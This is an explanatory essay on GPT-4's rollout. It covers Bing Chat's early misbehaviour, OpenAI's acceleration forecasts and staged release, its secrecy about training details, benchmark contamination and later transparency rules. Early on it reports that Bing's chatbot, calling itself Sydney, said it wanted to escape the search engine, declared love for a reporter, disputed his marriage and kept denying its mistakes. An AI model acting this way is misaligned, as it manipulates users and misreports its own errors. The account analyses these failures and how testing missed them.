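Microsoft introduced the new Bing on 7 February 2023, with Altman at the event. The company said the chatbot ran on a new OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT, but did not identify the model as GPT-4 until 14 March. In the meantime, the press had to guess which model it was. Mollman (2023) described Bing as "powered by ChatGPT", and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* named GPT-3.5 as the model.

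Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours. It told him that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, and that it loved him. It also insisted that he was not happily married. Roose wrote that the conversation had left him "deeply unsettled". A reporter for GeekWire was impressed that it made complex inferences and did research without being asked, but found that it kept making basic mistakes and denying them.

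Microsoft published an explanation on 15 February, the evening before Roose's column appeared. The company said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give replies outside its intended tone. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes imitated the user's tone.

This explanation fits the way language models work. The model continues a text that includes its own earlier replies. If one reply is slightly melodramatic, the next is more likely to be melodramatic too, because such a text would usually continue that way. Microsoft's instructions at the start stay the same length as the conversation grows, so they make up a shrinking share of the model's input. Microsoft later called the problem "conversational drift".

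Two days after the explanation, Microsoft limited users to five questions per session and 50 a day. After five questions, the user had to start a new conversation, which removed the text that was pulling the model off course. Microsoft also stopped Bing from talking about itself. Many users complained that the restrictions had removed what made Bing interesting, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*. Within days Microsoft began to raise the limits.

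### Why testing missed it

In its paper for the British summit, Microsoft says it red-teamed the model extensively with OpenAI, then ran many rounds on Bing itself before the February preview. Some testers attacked the system, and others used it as ordinary people might, to find faults that appear without any attack.

But the length of the tests matters as well as their number. If a fault usually appears only after 15 questions, testers will probably miss it in ten thousand conversations of five questions each, but might find it in fifty conversations of 30. Microsoft had designed Bing Chat as a search tool, and people rarely ask a search engine 30 questions in a row. The company wrote in February that it had not fully expected people to use the chatbot for entertainment and general exploration.

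One of Microsoft's main quality measures was also poorly suited to the problem. It checked whether an answer was "grounded", that is, supported by the sources given to the model. Microsoft (2023) counted both web search results and the recent conversation as sources, so a reply that followed from an hour of strange conversation could count as grounded.

The complaints from India make it harder to excuse the failure as a surprise, because a user had described hostile replies on Microsoft's own forum more than two months before the launch. *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, a second Windows Central article, argued that this called into question the ethics of releasing Bing Chat so early. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unfinished GPT-4 into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed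 Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of consumer marketing, defended the approach to Axios that month, saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quoted him in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* and objected that companies should keep such products in the lab until they had fully tested them and made them safe.

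Microsoft could have taken the simple precaution of limiting session length from the start and relaxed the limit later. Mehdi was right that a lab cannot reproduce everything the public will do, and Microsoft fixed the worst of the problem within ten days of the launch. But the India test was already a trial with the public, and its value depended on somebody reading the complaints and acting on them.

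The episode is weaker evidence about the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March. The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, which collects evidence on the two companies' relationship, concludes that Bing Chat did not use the version OpenAI had trained with RLHF. If so, Roose talked to a model without the months of work on refusals and tone. A safety board that reviews a model once would need to know which version each product uses.

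### Would the release speed up a race?

OpenAI also worried that releasing GPT-4 could push other companies to move faster, lower their safety standards and bring more powerful AI sooner. In the system card, it called this "acceleration risk". OpenAI gave this risk as one of its reasons for spending eight months on safety work.

To study the risk of acceleration, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to the release, such as its timing, publicity and the way OpenAI sold access, would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's in 2020.

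OpenAI did not wait another six months, which would have moved the release to about September 2023. It also drew attention to the launch by publishing exam scores, naming well-known customers and having Brockman demonstrate the model in a live broadcast. In the system card, OpenAI remarks that recent releases had shown the limits of quiet publicity when a product is new and easy to use. It does not name those releases, but ChatGPT is the obvious example, because OpenAI had presented it as a modest research preview and it became famous within days.

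The forecast is hard to evaluate because OpenAI did not publish the number of forecasters, the signs of acceleration they considered or the size of the effects they predicted. The size matters because a delay might be very worthwhile if it slowed competitors by a year but would not be if it slowed them by only a week. OpenAI called the method experimental and did not explain how it weighed the result against the benefits of releasing the model.

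By March, a delay would also have achieved less than it might have a few months earlier, because Google and Anthropic were already reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4 was already public inside Bing. Google had announced its chatbot Bard the day before Microsoft's event in February, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4. For a delay to have its full benefit, Microsoft would have had to hold back as well.

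OpenAI also studied the effects between countries. It expected GPT-4 to affect international stability mainly by increasing demand for rival products abroad.

### A release in stages

OpenAI limited access to GPT-4 at first. ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, could use it up to a usage cap. Developers had to join a waiting list for the API, and OpenAI began inviting some of them on the first day. It offered a smaller group a version that could handle about 50 pages of text, and gave image input to a single partner, Be My Eyes, whose app helps blind and partially sighted people.

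Most of these limits had to do with computing capacity. OpenAI wrote in the launch post that it expected to be "severely capacity constrained" and would adjust the message cap to demand. The cap started at 100 messages every four hours. Within about a week, OpenAI had cut it to 25 every three hours, reducing the hourly allowance by two thirds. Developers on the waiting list got access as capacity allowed. The price also held down demand, at 3 cents per thousand input tokens and 6 cents per thousand output tokens, compared with 0.2 cents for GPT-3.5.

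According to the leaked account of the system, each running copy of GPT-4 occupied 128 A100s, which would help explain the shortage. OpenAI also needed chips for the much larger number of people who used ChatGPT for free. In July 2023, it opened the API to all developers with a record of payment.

OpenAI also had a safety reason to go slowly. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, from June 2023, Altman argued that a company cannot foresee in a lab every way people will use or abuse a system, and should release it gradually to a growing number of people, with safeguards. This is close to Mehdi's argument, but Altman put more weight on keeping the first groups small. A waiting list lets a company notice a problem while few people are affected, and a cap on messages slows large-scale abuse. The shortage of chips was a reason for the same restrictions, so outsiders cannot tell how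 strict OpenAI would have been if it had had enough chips.

Image input is the clearest case of OpenAI delaying a release for safety. OpenAI had finished training it in 2022, but people could use it to identify strangers from photographs, and its readings of medical images could be unreliable. Be My Eyes tested it with nearly 200 blind and partially sighted users between March and August 2023. Many of them wanted it to describe people's faces, so OpenAI had to decide how much the model should say about a person in a picture. The company began offering image input to ChatGPT subscribers in late September 2023, more than six months after the text version.

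## Deciding what to publish

On the day it released GPT-4, OpenAI published a 98-page document containing the technical report and the system card. A paragraph near the start lists what the company left out: the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. The list ends with "or similar", which could cover almost anything else about how OpenAI built the model. OpenAI gave two reasons for leaving these out, competition and the "safety implications" of such models, but didn't explain either.

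OpenAI described how it made GPT-4 in a few lines, and anyone who followed the field could have guessed what they said. The model is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. OpenAI trained it on public data, such as internet text, and on licensed data, then fine-tuned it with RLHF.

Most of the document covers test results and risks, including a few facts unflattering to OpenAI. The company left BIG-bench, a public collection of tests, out of the results because parts of it had accidentally got into the training data. It had also deliberately trained GPT-4 on some of the practice questions from GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the model's 92% score on GSM-8K is hard to compare with the scores of models that weren't trained on them. OpenAI also released Evals, its software for running such tests, as open source.

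### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI had published far more about GPT-2 and GPT-3. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) described GPT-2, and Brown and colleagues described GPT-3 a year later.

| Item | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.5 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters | Withheld |
| Architecture | 48 layers, 1,600 values wide | 96 layers, 12,288 values wide | "Transformer-style" |
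| Training data | 8 million web pages, with the method of choosing them | Five sources, with the size and share of each | Public and licensed data |
| Hardware | Not given | Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster, number not given | Withheld |
| Training compute | Not given | About 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | Withheld |
| Training settings | Batch size, but no learning rates | Batch size and learning rate for all eight models | Withheld |
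| Finished model | Released in stages over nine months | Not released | Not released |

GPT-2 was also the first model that OpenAI held back on safety grounds. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company announced that it would not release the dataset, the training code or the full model's weights (the values of its parameters), because people could use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a small version at once and larger ones over the following months, ending with the full model in November 2019. By then, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

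OpenAI predicted in its 2018 Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, though the Charter sentence it quoted in the GPT-2 announcement does not mention competition.

OpenAI withheld the finished GPT-2 model but published most of the details of how it was built. When it released GPT-4, it sold access to the model and kept such details secret. A fear of misuse explains the GPT-2 policy much better, because a spammer needs a working model and has no use for details such as the number of layers or the learning rate.

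OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and kept the weights private, but published enough for Meta to train OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, less than two years later. Even so, the GPT-3 paper has gaps. For example, Brown and colleagues identify two collections of books only as "Books1" and "Books2", so readers can't tell from the paper which books the model learned from.

### OpenAI's case for secrecy

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the fullest defense of the secrecy the day after the release, in an interview with Vincent for The Verge, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to develop, and that many companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change once it became easy to do great harm with such models.

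Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its mind about sharing research. Sutskever replied, "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that open-sourcing AI makes no sense if a company believes it will one day be extremely powerful, and predicted that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

Sutskever ranked the reasons in the same order in Fortune's report on the launch, calling the secrecy primarily a response to competition and safety a reason for the future (Kahn, 2023). In April he told an audience at Stanford that openness is beneficial because it stops the builders of AI from concentrating power in their own hands (Stanford eCorner, *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, 2023). He said the ability of current models was "not that high", but he thought it would be irresponsible to open-source powerful future models.

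OpenAI was mostly protecting its lead, according to its chief scientist. A defender of the decision could reasonably add that a company which expects to need secrecy later should start early, because openness is hard to end once rivals and researchers depend on it. But that argument would justify withholding details of almost any model.

Sutskever's answers also conflate open-sourcing a model with describing how it was built. Open-sourcing a model means releasing its weights, so that anyone can run it and remove its safeguards. Most of GPT-4's critics were asking only for a description of the data and design, like the one OpenAI had given for GPT-3, and a good argument against releasing weights does not show why a company should withhold a parameter count.

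### What critics said the secrecy cost

In *GPT-4 is bigger and better than ChatGPT—but OpenAI won't say why* (MIT Technology Review, 2023), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open-source models, said it was hard to judge how impressive GPT-4's results were without the technical details. He compared OpenAI's scientific communication to "press releases for products". His colleague Sasha Luccioni told Nature that closed models were "dead-ends in science". She said OpenAI could keep building on its own research, but nobody else could.

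No university could have afforded to train GPT-4 again, even with full instructions, but researchers can learn a lot from repeating parts of a project on a smaller scale. For example, OpenAI kept GPT-2's training data private but said it had collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three "karma" points. Other people used this description to build a public copy, OpenWebText.

Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, which makes tools for exploring large datasets, worked on a map of this copy, OpenWebText. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023), he reports that awful material was very easy to find in it. He argues that training data shapes a model's biases, so people need to know what is in the data to decide where not to use the model. He told Vincent that he would not trust a self-driving car that had never trained in snow. Nobody can build a similar copy of GPT-4's training data, because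 OpenAI did not explain how it chose the text.

Luccioni made a similar point about safety in Nature's *GPT-4 is here: what scientists think* (2023), saying that outsiders who do not know what the data is cannot trace a bias to its source or correct it. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had every right to keep business secrets but thought its secrecy set a bad precedent. He asked how researchers were supposed to suggest a solution when the model went wrong.

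Many of these critics also had a commercial interest. Hugging Face and Lightning AI depend on open models and tools, just as OpenAI depends on selling a closed one. Their argument about bias is still sound, and Sutskever conceded part of it. He told Vincent that if more people studied the models, "we would learn more about them, and that would be good".

### Did GPT-4 see the answers?

The secrecy also made GPT-4's test scores harder to trust, because outsiders could not check whether the training data contained the test questions, a problem researchers call contamination.

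The best evidence that this happened with GPT-4 comes from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The engineer Horace He found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor then looked more closely at 2021. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, they report that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. Most of its training data ends that month. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest the problem came from, without internet access.

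This doesn't affect the Codeforces score that OpenAI published, because OpenAI used recent problems and GPT-4 did very badly on them. But it shows that memorized answers can be mistaken for skill. Few other exams have questions that outsiders can easily sort by date, so only OpenAI could properly check those exams for memorization.

To check whether test questions had appeared in the training data, OpenAI's software removed the spaces and punctuation from each question, picked three random stretches of 50 characters, and searched the data for exact matches. If any of the three matched, the question counted as contaminated. Narayanan and Kapoor call this method superficial because it misses reworded questions. If a website had copied a bar exam question but changed a name or a number every 40 characters, no stretch of 50 characters would match, and the check would miss the question.

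The check can also be too strict, because it flags a question if the training data contains a passage the question quotes, even without the answer. It flagged 39% of the LSAT questions. GPT-4 scored 163 on the whole exam and 167 without the flagged questions. Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* objects that no human has taken an LSAT made up of only the remaining 61%, so nobody knows what a score of 167 on it means, and that the removed questions may have been the hardest. Still, the result gives no sign that GPT-4 did well on the LSAT by remembering answers.

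A description of the training data like the one for GPT-3 would have helped with research on bias but not much with contamination. Outsiders would have to search the data itself to find out whether it contained a particular test question, and OpenAI had not allowed that for GPT-3 either. OpenAI could have let a trusted outside group run the search without publishing anything, which would have given its competitors little advantage.

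### The copyright question

Some critics suspected a third reason for the secrecy, which was to protect OpenAI from lawsuits over its training data. By March 2023, artists and the photo agency Getty Images were suing companies that had trained image generators on their work. Schmidt pointed out that such lawsuits are harder to bring if nobody knows what is in the training data.

When Vincent asked Sutskever about this, he answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material. His silence doesn't show whether it did, because a company's lawyers would probably advise against answering either way. Legal risk is a plausible motive for withholding the data, but it would not explain why OpenAI withheld the size of the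 model or the number of chips.

### Who could have used the details?

Patel and Wong opened their July 2023 leak by saying that OpenAI was hiding GPT-4's design because others could copy it, not because of "some existential risk to humanity". They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese companies to have equally capable models soon. Sutskever had said something similar in milder terms in March.

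The two official reasons can be tested by asking who would have gained from each withheld item. These are rough judgments:

| Withheld item | Value to someone planning harm | Value to a competitor | Still secret after July 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and architecture | Almost none | High: shows which design works at scale | Leaked in detail, but unconfirmed |
| Hardware | None | Low: mostly shows the budget | Leaked, but unconfirmed |
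| Training compute | None | Moderate: gives a target | Outsiders could calculate it from the leak |
| Dataset construction | Low: could help to extract private text from the model | High | Mostly |
| Training method | Low, except for the safety training | High | Mostly |

Someone who wanted to use GPT-4 for fraud could buy access for a few cents, but to build a model from OpenAI's training recipe they would have needed thousands of chips and tens of millions of dollars. The most useful information for getting past GPT-4's safeguards would be how OpenAI trained it to refuse requests, and OpenAI published a good deal about that, including part of the rubric it used to grade refusals.

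Only governments and large companies could have used the recipe. Some of them might have built a dangerous model or released one carelessly, and OpenAI worried in the system card about speeding up a race. This is the best safety argument for the secrecy. But it depends on slowing competitors down, which also served OpenAI's commercial interest, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI kept the recipe secret for safety or for commercial advantage.

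Because of the leaks, secrecy gave OpenAI less protection from rivals after July 2023. A rival that heard GPT-4 was a mixture of experts could test the idea on small models within weeks, regardless of who had said it. Researchers remained nearly as badly off as before, because they could not treat an anonymous number as data.

People who left also took knowledge with them. On 12 July 2023, two days after the leak, Elon Musk announced a new AI company, xAI. Its founders included Igor Babuschkin and Kyle Kosic, who had both worked on GPT-4's pretraining, and Greg Yang, first author on the paper about μP, the method OpenAI probably used for transferring settings.

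Patel and Wong were right that others could match GPT-4. In July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4's release, Meta gave away the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which scored about as well on MMLU. OpenAI's secrecy may have delayed such models by some months, but there is no good way to measure the delay. By October 2026, when OpenAI shut down the last version of GPT-4, the design could hardly have helped a competitor, but the company still had not published the model's size.

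### The promise to third parties

In the paragraph that lists what it withheld, OpenAI said it was committed to independent auditing. It also planned to share further technical details with "additional third parties", who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

OpenAI gave no date for keeping the promise, named no recipients and did not require anyone to publish the advice. It could have kept the promise or forgotten it without the public finding out. The outside work on record examined what GPT-4 did, not how OpenAI had built it. The red team and the Alignment Research Center, for instance, tested its answers and its ability to act. Sutskever told Vincent that some academic and research institutions had access to OpenAI's systems, but people can use a model without seeing its training data.

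Independent testing became more regular with later models. British and American government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its full release in December 2024. These tests were a kind of audit, though again of the model's behavior.

In 2024, lawyers for authors and for the New York Times, who were suing OpenAI over copyright, inspected its training data under confidentiality rules. This gave them closer access to the data than scientists had.

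Jess Whittlestone, who led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, said in Vincent's article that OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy, but she worried about the concentration of power. She thought companies should not decide alone what to keep secret, and that independent bodies should play a larger part in examining the risks.

### What became normal

In October 2023, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere began to score AI companies on their openness, with one point for each of 100 kinds of information a company could disclose. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) cited OpenAI's stated refusal to be transparent as an example of the industry's lack of openness.

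OpenAI did fairly well at first. In the 2023 index, where it was scored on GPT-4, it came second among the six companies that have appeared in every edition. Only about a third of the points concerned what goes into building a model, such as data and compute. The rest covered matters such as risks and rules for users, on which OpenAI had published a lot.

Two years later OpenAI was second to last of the six. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average had fallen from 58 to about 41. OpenAI's score, now based on its o3 model, fell by 14 points, and Meta's fell by 29.

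Part of the fall is due to a change in the test. The team replaced many of the questions and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), set stricter standards for several others. It also added companies, including two of the three with the lowest scores. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but none of them in 2025.

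The details OpenAI withheld in 2023 are now among those AI companies disclose least. Wan and colleagues found companies most opaque about their training data, their training compute, and how people use their models and what effects that use has. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, a problem Narayanan and Kapoor had raised about GPT-4. IBM scored 95 out of 100 for transparency, so a company can sell models and still be open about them. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand such information, and it has less of a technical lead to protect than OpenAI had in 2023.

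Practice varies a good deal among OpenAI's rivals:

- Anthropic discloses nearly everything that OpenAI does and more, according to Wan and colleagues, but its main statement on compute, from December 2026, gives only an upper limit for most of that year's models.
- DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the size of its V3 model (671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active), its 14.8 trillion training tokens and its 2.8 million chip-hours. It revealed much less about where the text came from, and Wan and colleagues still count it among the relatively opaque companies.
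- Marin, the open project behind the Delphi models, publishes its data and training records as well as its models, though at a far smaller scale.

### OpenAI's open-weight models

Sutskever had predicted that everyone would soon see open-sourcing as unwise. In January 2025, after Sutskever had left OpenAI and days after DeepSeek released a strong open model, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* discussed whether the turn away from openness had been unnecessary or even bad for business, and Altman hinted that OpenAI would release open models.

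On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with public weights since GPT-2. The larger one is a mixture of experts with 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token. It has 36 layers with 128 experts each, and every token uses four experts in each layer. OpenAI also disclosed that training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% utilization, that would be about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or a seventh of the usual estimate for GPT-4.

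OpenAI had now published the size, the architecture and the main facts about the hardware, all of which it had withheld for GPT-4. It described the data only in general terms, as trillions of tokens of text with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge. Keeping the data secret even while giving the model itself away fits the suspicion about copyright. It also fits Sutskever's claim that data is technology, since a good dataset would help a competitor build its next model.

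The release raised the same question about misuse as GPT-2 had. Before publishing the weights, OpenAI trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that it was still below the company's threshold for high risk. That test addresses the danger of open weights far more directly than hiding a parameter count does. OpenAI still did not publish the weights of its most capable models.

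### What developers must tell regulators

Wan and colleagues do not expect market pressure to make companies more open about many of these subjects, and suggest that governments may need to intervene. The European Union has already done so through its AI Act, which since 2 August 2025 has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request.

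The contents, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods and main design choices, the origin and filtering of the data, the training compute and time, and the energy used. This list covers nearly everything OpenAI refused to disclose about GPT-4. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that do not comply.

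Most of this information remains confidential, so the law helps regulators more than scientists. The public gets a summary of the training data, which must name the main public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites. For someone in Schmidt's position, this summary offers more than OpenAI provided for GPT-4 but less than it provided for GPT-3, because it does not have to give each source's share in training.

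Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 ten months before that deadline, so the company may never have had to tell a regulator how large the model was.
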